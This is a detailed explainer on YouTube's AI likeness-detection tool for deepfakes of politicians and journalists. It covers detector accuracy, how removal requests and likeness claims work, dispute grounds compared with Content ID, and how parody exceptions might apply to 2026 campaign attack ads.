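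Commercial detectors did better. The best one for video was right about 78% of the time, still below the accuracy Chandra and colleagues expected from a human forensic analyst. The test was probably harder than sorting ordinary uploads, because people tend to send detection services videos they already doubt, though those are also the videos a candidate most needs help with.

In a second test with similar results, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea evaluated 16 leading detectors and found none that could reliably identify real-world deepfakes (Le et al., 2025, *Systematization and Benchmarking of Deepfake Detectors in a Unified Framework*). One detector, trained on celebrities' faces, did significantly worse on people who were not famous. If YouTube's detector had a similar weakness, it would work better for a president than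 for a candidate for county office.

Many detectors also focus on the face and can miss changes elsewhere in the picture. *Towards a Universal Synthetic Video Detector* (Kundu et al., 2025), by a team from the University of California, Riverside, and Google, describes a system that examines the whole frame. It can therefore handle an altered background or a scene that is entirely AI-made. This would help with a fake that places a politician's real face in a meeting that never took place. Google took part in the research, but that does not establish that YouTube uses the system.

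Training detectors on more generators helps them with unfamiliar ones. *Community Forensics* (Park and Owens, 2025) trained detectors on 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators. Performance improved as generators were added, even when the new ones resembled earlier ones. The experiment used still images, so the gain may not carry over fully to video. But it suggests that YouTube could do better than the open-source detectors did, because its parent company builds video generators and YouTube receives an enormous variety of uploads.

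None of these results measures YouTube's tool. The fakes that Chandra and colleagues collected circulated in 2024, before Google released Veo 3, and both generators and detectors have changed since. The results are good evidence that a high score on a laboratory test is a poor predictor of performance on new fakes, but weaker evidence of how any particular detector performs in late 2026.

### Why a good detector still flags mostly real videos

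If fakes are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly real videos. Suppose, again with invented rates, that 1,000 new videos show a politician and 10 of them are fake. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real videos would find 9 of the 10 fakes, but it would also flag about 50 of the 990 real videos. The politician's staff would get a list of about 59 videos, of which fewer than one in six is fake.

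The general formula for the share of flagged videos that are fake is:

share = (*p* × *c*) ÷ (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w*)

Here *p* is the proportion of all videos that are fake, *c* is the proportion of fakes the detector catches, and *w* is the proportion of real videos it wrongly flags. In the example, this gives 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%.

The share of flagged videos that are fake depends heavily on how often the person appears in real footage. If 100 of the 1,000 videos were fake, the same detector would flag 90 fakes and 45 real videos, so two-thirds of the list would be fake. Leading politicians are at a disadvantage because, although forgers target them often, broadcasters and supporters upload far more real footage of them.

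The result also depends on the detector. One that was right 78% of the time about both real and fake videos, a rough stand-in for the best commercial detector that Chandra and colleagues tested, would flag about 8 of the 10 fakes along with 218 real videos. One that caught 90% of the fakes and wrongly flagged only 1% of the real videos would list 9 fakes and about 10 real videos. For someone with a lot of genuine coverage, reducing false alarms therefore shortens the list far more than catching slightly more fakes lengthens it.

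Deepfake detection also removes some face-matching errors. Most strangers the system mistakes for the politician will appear in real footage. If all of them did, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of real videos would reduce the 20 false matches a day in the earlier example to one. YouTube could then lower the threshold for a face match, and so miss fewer faces, if its deepfake detector was good enough. YouTube has not disclosed whether it combines the two checks in this way.

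### What appears in the review list

YouTube warns that the list of matches may include real footage of an enrolled person, such as short clips from their own videos that other channels have uploaded. A match is therefore only a reason for someone to look at the video.

Letting some real footage through is useful because the enrolled person can often tell in seconds whether a video is fake when a detector cannot. They know whether they gave the speech or recorded the advertisement. If YouTube showed them only the videos it was nearly certain were fake, they would never get the chance to identify the more convincing ones. Checking false alarms takes time, which YouTube reduces a little by letting them filter the list by a video's views or a channel's subscribers, so that a campaign can start with the fakes that have the largest audience.

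YouTube also admits that the tool misses some fakes and says it is "still tuning the software". It invites enrolled people who find a missed fake to report the video and send feedback.

An empty list is therefore hard to interpret, because there may be no fakes or the tool may have missed them, and the enrolled person cannot tell which. YouTube tells people with no matches that this is normal and means the system has not detected unauthorised use of their face. A campaign that took an empty list as proof that there were no fakes could be less prepared than one that kept searching by hand.

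### Whether voice detection has launched

The tool still searched only for faces in May 2026, when it opened to adults and Android Authority (2026) described it as searching for "facial likeness". TechSpot's October 2025 report that the tool combined facial and voice recognition was almost certainly a mistake, because YouTube later stated on its help page that the tool detected only visual matches and that it was working to add audio in 2026. People who signed up already consented to a future voice search, for which YouTube said it would process audio from their videos and might ask for a voice sample "later".

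Reports of YouTube's annual product event in September 2026 conflicted on whether voice detection had launched. Qureshi wrote that YouTube had "expanded" the technology and that it helped creators find copies of their voice and face. The headline of El Destape's *Nuevas reglas en la cultura digital* (2026) also said that YouTube was implementing face and voice detection, but the article itself used the future tense, saying that likeness detection would come to mobile devices to find matches of both kinds. On 5 October, Stout wrote that speaking-voice detection would follow "later this year". Most likely, YouTube announced the feature in September without launching it, and some reporters treated the announcement as a launch.

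Diab explains that the tool YouTube began to introduce on 4 December covers only the singing voices of participating artists. These artists or their representatives can request removal of the content or leave it up, according to Flynn (2026) in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*. YouTube had announced technology to identify synthetic singing in September 2024, more than two years before the first release, according to a report that Nieman Lab excerpted.

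A singing-voice detector is of little use to a politician or a reporter. The December announcement also does not fulfil the promise to detect speaking voices by the end of the year, which was then less than four weeks away. On the available evidence, speaking-voice detection is still only planned.

It is also unclear what the planned feature would find. Both Stout and Macdonald describe voice as a way to make matches more accurate, which suggests a second check on videos where the system has already found a face. Speaker recognition works much like face recognition. A network turns a recording into a list of numbers and compares it with a reference. If a voice check wrongly matched one stranger in a thousand, and its errors were independent of the face matcher's, it would reduce a false-match rate of one in a million to one in a billion. In the earlier example, 20 false matches a day would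 become one every 50 days. But requiring a voice match could miss fakes that show a politician's face without imitating their voice.

A second check of this kind would not find a fake that shows no face, such as the imitations of Keir Starmer's voice that play over slides. When the voice plays over muted real footage instead, the system might recognise Starmer but then discard the video because his face is not AI-generated. To find both kinds of video, YouTube would have to search the audio of every upload for enrolled voices, as its new tool does for singers. The consent form refers to a search for "audio likeness", which appears to allow this. For now, a politician whose voice has been cloned has to find and report the video manually.

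## What can the person do about a match?

Suppose a state senate candidate opens her review list and finds a deepfake of herself endorsing her opponent. She can ask YouTube to remove it, and YouTube can refuse. If YouTube blocks the video, the uploader can dispute the block. YouTube has described each side's options but has published few deadlines, which matters a great deal if the election is a week away.

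### Three choices in the review list

The list gives each video's title, upload date, channel and view count, and YouTube flags some matches as higher priority, according to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication about search marketing. For each match, the candidate can file a likeness removal request or a copyright removal request, or archive the video.

The likeness removal request is the option meant for deepfakes. YouTube fills in her legal name and email address, and she supplies the other details. She can withdraw the request through a link in the confirmation email.

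She can file a copyright removal request against a video that reuses footage she owns, such as a campaign advertisement. YouTube recommends this for unauthorised copies of real footage, which it will not remove as a likeness violation. She must first consider whether an exception applies, such as fair use, the US rule that allows some unlicensed copying for purposes like criticism and news reporting.

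A copyright request will be of little use to many politicians and reporters, because a broadcaster usually owns the copyright in the interviews it films, and a wholly AI-made video may not copy any footage. If a request succeeds, the uploader's channel receives a formal penalty called a copyright strike. The uploader can then file a counter notification, which is a legal request to restore the video. The person who made the copyright request has 10 business days to show that they have started a legal action, or YouTube puts the video back.

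If she archives the match, it leaves her review list but stays on YouTube. This suits genuine news clips and jokes she doesn't mind. She can return to an archived video at any time and file a removal request, but the video may gain views in the meantime.

### Who can act for the candidate

Under its general guidelines, YouTube normally expects people to file their own privacy complaints. It rejects complaints from co-workers, employees, companies and most relatives. It makes exceptions for legal representatives, for parents and guardians, and for people who are vulnerable or have no internet access. A close relative can also complain on behalf of someone who has died.

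The rules on who can file a request are looser for people who use likeness detection. YouTube treats anyone with the role of Manager, Editor or Editor (limited) on the candidate's channel as her authorised representative and asks for no further verification. A press secretary with one of these roles can file the request for her, which a co-worker normally could not do. For a busy politician, this may be nearly as useful as the search for matches.

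A fake the tool missed has to go through the ordinary privacy process, where it is less clear what the press secretary can do. The complaint form offers "Co-worker/Friend" as a relationship to the person depicted, but the general guidelines rule out complaints from co-workers, so a lawyer's complaint would be safer.

Newsrooms could use channel roles in the same way. PPC Land (2026) reports that France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, agreed in April 2026 to adopt the tool to protect its presenters.

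### What the uploader is told, and when

The candidate chooses a likeness removal request. YouTube's notice to the uploader contains the video's address and the times at which she appears, but not her name or contact details, according to YouTube's *Submit a Privacy Complaint against AI-generated or other synthetic or altered content*. Before YouTube reviews the request, the uploader may have a chance to delete the video, or to trim or blur the part at issue with YouTube's tools. If they delete it, YouTube closes the complaint. Making the video private is not enough, because they could make it public again.

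When YouTube extended its privacy process to AI fakes in 2024, it gave uploaders 48 hours to act. That period no longer appears in the guidelines. YouTube now says it "may" give the uploader time, at its discretion, and does not specify how much. On the complaint form, however, YouTube promises the uploader an opportunity to respond, again without a time limit.

The change could help or hurt the candidate. YouTube can now act on an urgent fake immediately, whereas a fixed 48-hour period could have taken up the last weekend of a campaign. But it can also wait longer, and it sets no deadline for its own decision. A candidate who files a request five days before the vote cannot know whether she will have an answer by polling day.

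### How YouTube judges the request

If the video is still up after any time allowed to the uploader, YouTube's operations team reviews the request. The reviewers may see a screenshot from the candidate's selfie video, which helps them pick her out. In its privacy guidelines, YouTube lists these factors for AI-made or AI-altered content:

- whether the content is altered or synthetic
- whether viewers are told that it is
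- whether the person is uniquely identifiable
- whether the content is realistic
- whether it contains parody, satire or other public interest value
- whether it shows a public figure or well-known person in sensitive behaviour, such as committing a crime, acting violently, or endorsing a product or political candidate

For privacy complaints in general, YouTube also considers:

- newsworthiness
- consent
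- whether the information is already publicly available

YouTube lists false endorsements, like the one in the example, among its sensitive behaviours, but the outcome is still uncertain if the video is also satire. YouTube makes the final decision and emails it to the candidate. It describes no way to appeal if it rejects a request.

She may still have another option if someone passes the whole channel off as hers. YouTube's *Impersonation policy* prohibits using a person's AI-generated likeness to imply falsely that they own or authorise a channel. It is part of the Community Guidelines, which apply whether or not the target complains. A spokesperson told Tubefilter in 2024 that AI imitations of real people are otherwise allowed on YouTube unless a privacy complaint succeeds (*YouTube will remove videos that include “realistic” genAI recreations of people’s faces*). A deepfake that breaks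 no other rule can therefore stay up indefinitely if nobody entitled to complain does so.

### Likeness claims

In August 2026, YouTube announced that it would show AI likeness claims and copyright claims under one "Claims" menu. A likeness claim restricts a video because it contains an AI-made or AI-altered version of a particular person's face or voice. According to YouTube's help article, as quoted by PPC Land, these claims "can block a video from being viewed completely". A video that imitates several people can receive several claims.

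The uploader learns of a claim by email and can leave it in place or dispute it. A label disclosing the use of AI does not prevent a claim, because telling viewers that a face is synthetic does not give the uploader permission to use it. The label may still help the uploader earlier, since disclosure is one factor YouTube considers when it judges a removal request.

Claims also apply to private videos and to unlisted ones, which only people with the link can watch. PPC Land warns that this could affect an advertisement an agency has uploaded for a client to approve. A campaign that makes AI videos of its opponents could face the same problem before it publishes anything.

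A likeness claim doesn't lead to a strike. YouTube told uploaders that even a valid claim "will not negatively impact your channel's overall standing, health, or features", according to Social Media Today. This protects a satirist who misjudges the rules, but a forger may also lose only one video and keep the channel. The main deterrent is YouTube's separate warning that it suspends accounts that violate people's privacy. YouTube does not specify how many violations lead to suspension.

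The new menu may also give the uploader more information. YouTube said the video's details page would show who filed a likeness claim and whose likeness it had detected. This seems to conflict with its promise not to tell uploaders who complained. Someone who uploads a deepfake of a well-known politician already knows whose face it is, but might now learn which aide or agency filed the claim.

### Whether a person reviews the video before the block

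The candidate has no separate button for making a likeness claim. In November 2026, Rijo still listed the same three choices for a match. YouTube calls the claims "privacy-based", and PPC Land describes one as a complaint by the person depicted or their representative. Most likely, the candidate files a removal request, YouTube accepts it, and the uploader then sees the result as a likeness claim.

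If so, someone at YouTube probably looks at the video before the company blocks it. YouTube has an operations team that reviews removal requests, and when it announced the pilot in March, it promised to evaluate parody and satire "when we receive requests for removal." But YouTube has not said whether review always comes before blocking, and it could block some videos first and examine them only if the uploader objects.

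Claims can extend to private videos, perhaps because an uploader might hide a public video after receiving a complaint and YouTube would want the claim to remain in force. A more automatic process could also explain this, since the candidate could not normally watch a private video and complain about it, but that explanation is less simple.

If YouTube reviews a complaint before blocking the video, a deepfake stays up while the candidate waits, but if it blocks first, a politician could suppress a genuine but embarrassing recording in the last days of a campaign by calling it AI-made. YouTube tries to discourage such false claims by requiring a statement of good faith on the complaint form and warning that complainants can lose their accounts for abuse.

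### The four grounds for a dispute

YouTube's August announcement also introduced four categories for disputing a likeness claim. The requirements in this table follow the descriptions in PPC Land and Social Media Today, and the examples are invented.

| Ground | What the uploader has to show | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Documented, verified permission from the person to use their face or voice | The candidate signed a release for an AI-made advertisement |
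| Parody, satire or public interest | A transformative use for comedy or criticism, or a newsworthy context | A news report replays part of a deepfake to debunk it |
| Content not altered or made with AI | An authentic, unedited recording with no synthetic changes | The video is a genuine recording of a speech |
| Claimed content doesn't appear | The video does not contain the face or voice of the person named | The speaker is a lookalike |

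YouTube has not explained what evidence it will accept. Consent should be the simplest ground to document, because a signed release either exists or does not. An earlier review is least likely to have helped with consent, since a reviewer cannot tell from a video whether the person agreed to it.

Authenticity could be much harder to prove. Someone who filmed a speech can supply the original file, but someone who posted a clip from a televised debate has only a copy. Taken literally, the requirement for an "unedited" recording would exclude an ordinary news report with a few cuts, although YouTube presumably means to exclude only deceptive changes.

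The last ground covers false matches. An enrolled person should notice most of these in the review list, but an aide checking hundreds of videos may not. A human impersonator could also rely on this ground, as well as the one for videos made without AI.

Some of these errors should be rare if a careful reviewer has already checked the video. YouTube provides for them anyway, which could mean that it expects its reviewers to make mistakes or that it blocks some videos before reviewing them. PPC Land notes that YouTube gave no timetable for deciding disputes and did not disclose whether a person reviews every one. Uploaders had some reason to ask about human review, since creators reported in November 2025 that YouTube had rejected other kinds of appeal within minutes.

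### How Content ID handles the same steps

Copyright holders still have more control over a match than enrolled people do.

| Step | Content ID | Likeness detection |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | A few thousand approved copyright holders | Adults who verify their identity, except in some countries |
| Videos searched | New uploads and older videos | New uploads, once each |
| Response to a match | YouTube automatically applies the copyright holder's chosen policy | The person reviews the match and can request removal |
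| Possible results | Block the video, earn from it or track its audience | Block or remove the video, or leave it up |
| Uploader's options after a claim | Leave the claim, remove the content, share revenue or dispute | Leave the claim or dispute |
| Who decides a dispute | The copyright holder, at first | YouTube has not specified |
| Time allowed for a reply | 30 days for a dispute, 7 for an appeal | No published limit |

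When a copyright holder adds a new file, Content ID also runs a "legacy scan" of videos already on YouTube, starting with recent and popular ones, according to YouTube's *What is a claim?*. A similar scan for faces would help a candidate who enrols late.

The dispute process differs even more. Under Content ID, the uploader's dispute goes to the copyright holder, who has 30 days to reply before the claim lapses. If the copyright holder rejects the dispute, the uploader may be able to appeal, and the copyright holder then has seven days to drop the claim or file a formal copyright removal request. An uploader whose video is blocked may be able to skip the dispute and go straight to the appeal. After a formal request, the uploader can file a counter notification, and the copyright holder then has to sue to keep the video down.

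Each round of a copyright dispute requires more of the copyright holder, who must eventually be willing to go to court. YouTube has not described a similar process for likeness claims, so an uploader cannot force the candidate to defend her claim before a judge.

YouTube also makes more of the decisions itself when a dispute is about a face. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* explains that copyright holders review disputes because the company cannot determine who owns a work or whether a use is fair. Yet YouTube does decide whether an AI video of a politician is parody or serves the public interest, which can be just as difficult. This helps critics of politicians, because under the Content ID procedure the politician in a satirical video would be the first to rule on the satirist's objection.

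### Earning money from a likeness

Copyright holders rarely use Content ID to take videos down. In 2025 they chose to earn money from more than 90% of claims, and by the end of 2024 they had received over $12 billion in advertising revenue through the system. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports these figures from YouTube's latest Copyright Transparency Report.

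An enrolled person cannot earn money from matched videos. YouTube was considering this option in March 2026 but had not introduced it by December. When YouTube launched singing-voice detection on 4 December, Flynn reported that artists could not yet earn from the videos the new tool finds. Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's recorded music business, told her that control and choice had to come first "and then that may lead to future opportunities", but he gave no date.

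Revenue sharing would make sense for a singer whose fans make AI covers, or for a creator who sees a harmless imitation as publicity. Politicians and journalists have much less to gain. They would have to leave a deepfake up to collect its advertising money, and viewers would keep seeing them say something they never said. A reporter who profited from a fake interview might damage their credibility further.

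### What the copyright figures suggest about disputes

YouTube did not disclose in August what share of likeness disputes succeed. The closest large set of figures comes from Content ID, which generated 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. That is about 8.7 million successful disputes, or one for every 290 claims. Uploaders who appealed after losing a dispute won 75% of the time.

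These percentages do not measure how often Content ID is wrong. A dispute counts as successful if the copyright holder releases the claim or fails to answer within 30 days, so some uploaders win because nobody replied. An undisputed claim may also be wrong. Most claims redirect advertising revenue and leave the video up, and an uploader with little money at stake may not bother to object.

A wrongful claim can also spread quickly. YouTube describes a news channel that uploaded public-domain footage of a NASA Mars rover as its own. Content ID then made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's.

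The dispute rate for faces could be higher because a likeness claim can block the whole video. It could also be higher if a likeness claim depends on a person's complaint, which would make it more like a manual Content ID claim. Uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims in 2024, compared with 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. But a forger with a disposable channel has little reason to dispute a claim and may upload the fake again instead.

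The share of disputes that uploaders win is even harder to predict. If forgers rarely file disputes, a larger share will come from satirists, newsrooms and people with genuine footage, who have better cases. But if YouTube decides the disputes itself, uploaders will no longer win automatically when a claimant misses a deadline. Copyright disputes often depend on a licence or fair use, while a dispute about a face may depend on whether a recording is real, which even good detectors often get wrong.

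Access also affects how often people misuse a tool. Only approved copyright holders can use Content ID. There are 7,626 of them, and 4,454 used it in 2025. Anyone can use YouTube's public copyright form, and YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the removal requests made through it to be probable false claims of ownership. The rate of attempted abuse was more than 10 times higher for the form than for the other copyright tools. Uploaders challenged 9.9% of removals made through the form, almost 20 times the dispute rate for Content ID.

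Like the copyright form, likeness detection is now open to a broad public, but its identity check guards against people claiming a likeness that isn't theirs, the equivalent of a false ownership claim in copyright. TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026) describes a recent copyright case in which the musician Samantha Shokin lost her own video of a Bulgarian folk song to an AI music company's claim.

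An identity check doesn't stop a real politician from objecting to a fair video. YouTube already counts "political actors attempting to censor political speech" among the people who abuse its copyright tools. A verified politician could try the same with a likeness removal request, and YouTube's reviewers would have to recognise that the video was genuine or satirical.

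## When does a fake of a public figure stay up?

YouTube leaves some deepfakes of politicians up. Its privacy guidelines allow for parody, satire and other content of public interest, so a reviewer has to judge a video's purpose as well as whether it is fake. When the pilot began, Leslie Miller told reporters that YouTube would probably leave up any "clear parody" of a world leader (Sato, 2026, *YouTube is expanding its AI deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*). Many AI-made campaign videos of 2026 looked real and used a joke to make a serious accusation, so they were not clear parody.

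### How the exceptions work

YouTube lists the factors its reviewers consider, but does not say how much each one matters or whether it counts for or against removal. Realism comes closest to a fixed requirement, because a video should show a "realistic" version of the person to qualify for removal. Even an insulting cartoon of a senator should therefore stay up after a removal request. A realistic video is presumably more likely to stay up if it is parody, satire or in the public interest, or if it is labelled as AI-made.

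YouTube's guidelines do not define parody, satire or public interest. Broadly, parody imitates someone for comic effect, and satire uses ridicule to criticise. Public interest is broader, and a video could qualify without being funny, for example by reconstructing a meeting described in a court record.

The exceptions apply to everyone but matter more for officials than for entertainers. A fake of a singer usually exploits the singer's talent or fame, and the main issues are whether the singer agreed and who earns the money. A fake of a governor is often a comment on the governor's conduct in office, and voters have an interest in hearing such criticism even when it is unfair. Officials also have more reason to want a video removed. Amjad Hanif said that creators request few removals because most of their matches are "fairly benign or additive to their overall business", but Sato pointed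 out that politicians may not see it the same way.

Journalists are somewhere in between. Comedians have always imitated famous presenters, and a presenter's conduct can be a matter of public interest. But a fake of a newsreader delivering an invented report isn't commentary on the newsreader, so the exceptions should rarely protect it. Labeling the fake as AI-made may not be enough to keep it up either. According to Rijo, Italy's data protection authority found that disclosure did not remove the harm in a decision about AI-made depictions of the journalist Enrico Mentana.

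### The factor that counts against a video

YouTube considers whether a video shows a public figure in "sensitive behavior" such as committing a crime or endorsing a candidate. YouTube does not say so, but this factor probably favours removal, because a fake endorsement can mislead voters or customers and a fake video of a crime can ruin a career.

This factor can conflict with the exception for satire, because satirists often accuse politicians of crimes. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, posted a fictional video of President Trump and his top officials crying in handcuffs, as CNN's Dale reports in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*. YouTube does not explain which consideration should prevail. A sensible reviewer would probably decide by how realistic the video is. The handcuffs video could stay up if nobody would believe it, while a convincing clip of a senator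 taking a bribe could come down even if its maker called it satire.

The factor also has little bearing on the typical AI attack ad of 2026. Campaigns mostly made their opponents look vain, extreme or ridiculous, and YouTube's examples of sensitive behaviour include none of these.

### Five campaign videos

YouTube has not announced a decision on any of the videos in this table. The last column is a prediction based on the published factors and assumes the person shown files a removal request.

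| Video | What is invented | Disclosure of AI | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diaper Diplomacy's politicians as babies | The whole scene | YouTube label | Stays up |
| Stacy Garrity's ad with a fake Josh Shapiro | His speech | The fake Shapiro mentions it | Stays up |
| Senate Leadership Fund's ads about Jon Ossoff | His beauty treatments | None | Probably stays up |
| Republican Senate committee's video of James Talarico | The performance and some remarks | Small, mostly faint text | Probably stays up, but a close case |
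| Ken Paxton's ad about Talarico | The scene and his words | Not reported | Could go either way |

The prediction also assumes that each fake is on YouTube, which is uncertain for some. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) links to a YouTube copy of one of the Ossoff ads, but links to copies of the Paxton and Garrity ads on X.

The easiest case is Diaper Diplomacy, a YouTube channel of political parodies that often portrays public figures as children. In December 2025 Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman from Texas, shared one of its videos, in which she appears as a baby and accuses a baby Trump of rigging elections. The Texas Tribune found YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" label on it. The video is not realistic, so a removal request from Trump should fail before YouTube has to weigh its satirical value.

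Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, made a more realistic joke about Shapiro, the Democratic governor. Her fake Shapiro says the ad "was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers", and that he fast-tracked data centres in the state right after they gave him $5 million in political contributions. Few politicians would say this about themselves, and the reference to AI is another clue that the ad is fake. The line about contributions hints at a corrupt bargain, which brings the ad closer to sensitive behaviour than the other four, but accepting a contribution is not in itself a crime.

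The ads about Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, contain no such clue. The Senate Leadership Fund, a group aligned with Senate Republicans, depicted him having beauty treatments. *Ossoff Holds Virtual Conference as New Makeup Ad Drops* (Buis, 2026) reports that the narrator of one ad, released on 4 September 2026, tells Ossoff to "put down the mascara and join the real world". Ossoff said the ad should "come down immediately".

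The ads exaggerate news reports about Ossoff's campaign spending on hair and makeup, which is a fair subject for ridicule. The treatments they show are embarrassing but not criminal, though a viewer could easily believe that someone had filmed him in a salon. YouTube would probably leave the ads up as satire, because their main accusations concern his spending and his votes on tax, which viewers can check without relying on the pictures. One of the ads was on YouTube when Solender wrote on 19 October, but that doesn't mean YouTube had approved it, since Ossoff may never have filed a request.

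The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's Senate campaign arm, released its video of Talarico on 11 March, the day after YouTube opened the pilot. The video shows a fake version of Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading out the real Talarico's social media posts. Hany Farid called the fake "hyper-realistic". The fake Talarico also adds remarks such as "So true, so true" and "Oh I love this one too!" These additions make up about 30 of the roughly 170 words he speaks in the NRSC's transcript.

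A candidate's own statements about race, religion and gender are of public interest, and the narrator introduces the video as a "dramatic reading". Both facts favour keeping it up. The added remarks weaken that case because they make Talarico seem proud in 2026 of posts that mostly date from 2021. Dale found no evidence that he had made such remarks. A person familiar with the committee's thinking defended the video as Talarico's "real words" but had no comment on the additions.

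Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, invented much more. His fake Talarico defaces a Bible with crayon and recites a mock creation story in which God is non-binary and creates six genders. The real Talarico had written that in his faith "God is non-binary", so the ad exaggerates his view. The crayon and the mock scripture suggest satire. But a viewer who remembers the real remark may believe the invented ones, and many Texans would consider defacing a Bible a serious offence. YouTube's list of sensitive behaviours is not complete, so a reviewer could count defacing a Bible as one. Of the five videos, this one gives its subject the strongest grounds for removal.

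### What makes a case hard

A video can mislead even when it draws on a politician's real words. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, released an AI-made ad in which Talarico rolls out a welcome mat at the border for cheering men with guns. He had said that the border should have a welcome mat "and a lock on the door", as Tuquero (2026) reports for PolitiFact, but the group left out the lock. A reviewer who checked only whether Talarico had mentioned a welcome mat would miss the distortion.

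Some deepfakes mix real and fake footage. The Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, inserted AI-made clips into Governor Abigail Spanberger's real response to the State of the Union address, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Viewers who recognise the real speech may be more likely to believe the fake clips.

A disclosure can also be easy to miss. The words "AI GENERATED" are on screen for almost all of the NRSC's video, but Farid overlooked them the first time he watched it. Kat Wall, a Republican candidate for the Texas House, posted a YouTube video with a fake version of her opponent, Angelia Orr, and deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. The narrator calls it a parody only at the end, when some viewers will have left. YouTube's reviewers consider whether a video discloses its use of AI, but the privacy guidelines set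 no standard for the size or timing of the notice.

Labels can disappear when other people repeat or copy a video. In late 2025 the NRSC put a small AI disclaimer on an ad about Ossoff, but a Newsmax story about the ad the next day did not mention AI (*AI is coming for your kids and votes. Georgia should act now*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). On YouTube, anyone who reposts a video has to disclose the use of AI again. YouTube expanded automatic labelling in May 2026, using metadata and SynthID watermarks, which should catch some copies whose uploaders don't disclose it.

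Garrity's ad would become much more deceptive if someone cut the reference to AI and kept the next sentence, because Shapiro would appear to confess to doing favours for donors. YouTube could reasonably keep the full ad and remove the clip, but Shapiro's staff would then have to find and report each misleading copy.

YouTube does not list the maker's identity as a factor, but it could influence a decision. An attack ad by a rival campaign is political speech, which free-expression rules exist to protect, but the rival also has a strong motive to mislead. YouTube's *Elections*, a page about its general content rules, describes a possible public-interest exception for material such as "national political candidates on the campaign trail". This probably refers mainly to genuine speeches and rallies. If reviewers applied the same reasoning to AI-made ads, Paxton would have more freedom than an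 anonymous uploader to post a fake of Talarico.

### Rules that do not depend on a complaint by the target

YouTube treats likeness removal requests as privacy matters, separately from its rules on misleading content, as Engadget noted in *New YouTube policy lets you request the removal of AI-generated content*. The requests protect the person in the video rather than the voters who might believe it. Under its rules on misleading content, YouTube can remove or label a video even if the politician never complains.

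YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies* apply the rule on manipulated footage only to videos that mislead viewers and "may pose a serious risk of egregious harm", such as one altered to make a candidate falsely announce that they are dropping out. But in 2020 YouTube also applied the rule to a less drastic fake, a video of Nancy Pelosi slowed down to make her seem drunk, according to Axios' *YouTube adjusts line on political misinformation* (2020). Talarico could cite that decision against Paxton's ad, which seems at least as damaging, though Paxton has a better claim to satire.

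This rule carries harsher penalties than a likeness claim, which never leads to a strike. A first violation usually brings a warning, and YouTube may remove a channel that receives three strikes within 90 days. YouTube makes exceptions for content in the public interest and for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context, but warns that this is "not a pass to promote misinformation".

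Besides fake channels, YouTube's impersonation policy prohibits using AI to make a famous person appear to be a willing participant in a video. It also prohibits passing off a fake speech as real with an AI voice and false metadata, such as a misleading title. Read literally, the first prohibition could cover the NRSC's video of Talarico. Disclosure is "not a free pass", but reviewers also consider whether a video is parody and whether it features public officials, so the result is about as hard to predict as that of a privacy complaint.

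Under other rules, the video stays up but needs a label. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires uploaders to disclose realistic AI content but not unrealistic content. For election videos, the label appears in both the player and the description. The Senate Leadership Fund therefore probably had to disclose its use of AI when it put the Ossoff ads on YouTube, even though Georgia law did not require disclosure.

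Paid election ads have their own disclosure rule. Advertisers must tick a box if an ad uses synthetic content that inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events, according to Google's *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)*. Google then adds a notice to some formats, including ads in Shorts on mobile phones, and advertisers must add their own to the rest, according to Search Engine Land's *Google tightens disclosure rules for synthetic content in political ads*.

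Google can also remove a paid ad. Global News reported that Google took down a deepfake of Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, promoting a "robot trader" and suspended the advertisers' accounts. That ad was an investment scam and couldn't plausibly be defended as political comment. Google told theBreaker.news that it prohibits deepfakes intended to deceive users about political issues, but a campaign could reply that its ad is satire.

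YouTube also used its spam rules in April 2026 to remove the channel of Explosive Media, a pro-Iran group that made Lego-themed videos mocking President Trump, according to MacDonald (2026) in *YouTube removes pro-Iran channel producing anti-Trump videos*. In September it took action against accounts that the news site Semafor had named in a report earlier that week, according to Tani and Massara (2026) in *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’*.

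The Explosive Media decision shows the limits of the exception for parody. A likeness request from Trump would almost certainly have failed, because nobody would mistake a Lego figure for real footage. YouTube removed the videos under its rules on "spam, deceptive practices and scams", so it didn't have to decide whether they were satire. The channel may well have broken those rules, but a satirist who reads only the privacy guidelines could overestimate how safe their work is.

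### Whether officials could silence critics

Likeness detection gives officials a list of AI-made videos about them and an easy way to object to each one. Officials could use it against videos that mock them as well as videos that deceive viewers. YouTube acknowledges that political actors have used copyright complaints this way. In 2014 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, documented copyright complaints by Ares Rights, a Spanish firm, against videos critical of Ecuador's government.

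Copyright complaints also led YouTube to take down videos from John McCain's US presidential campaign, after broadcasters objected to short news clips in them. In October 2008 the campaign protested and asked YouTube to examine the legal merits of complaints against political videos before removing them, but YouTube declined.

YouTube can refuse a bad likeness request more freely than a bad copyright notice. Under US copyright law, a platform that ignores a valid removal notice risks losing its protection against liability for what users upload. A request under YouTube's own privacy guidelines carries no such legal risk. Civil liberties groups fear that takedown duties in the NO FAKES Act would push platforms to remove lawful speech, according to Intelligibberish's *YouTube Opens Deepfake Detection Tool to Politicians and Journalists* (2026). That concern is about the bill, which YouTube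 supports, and not about the current tool.

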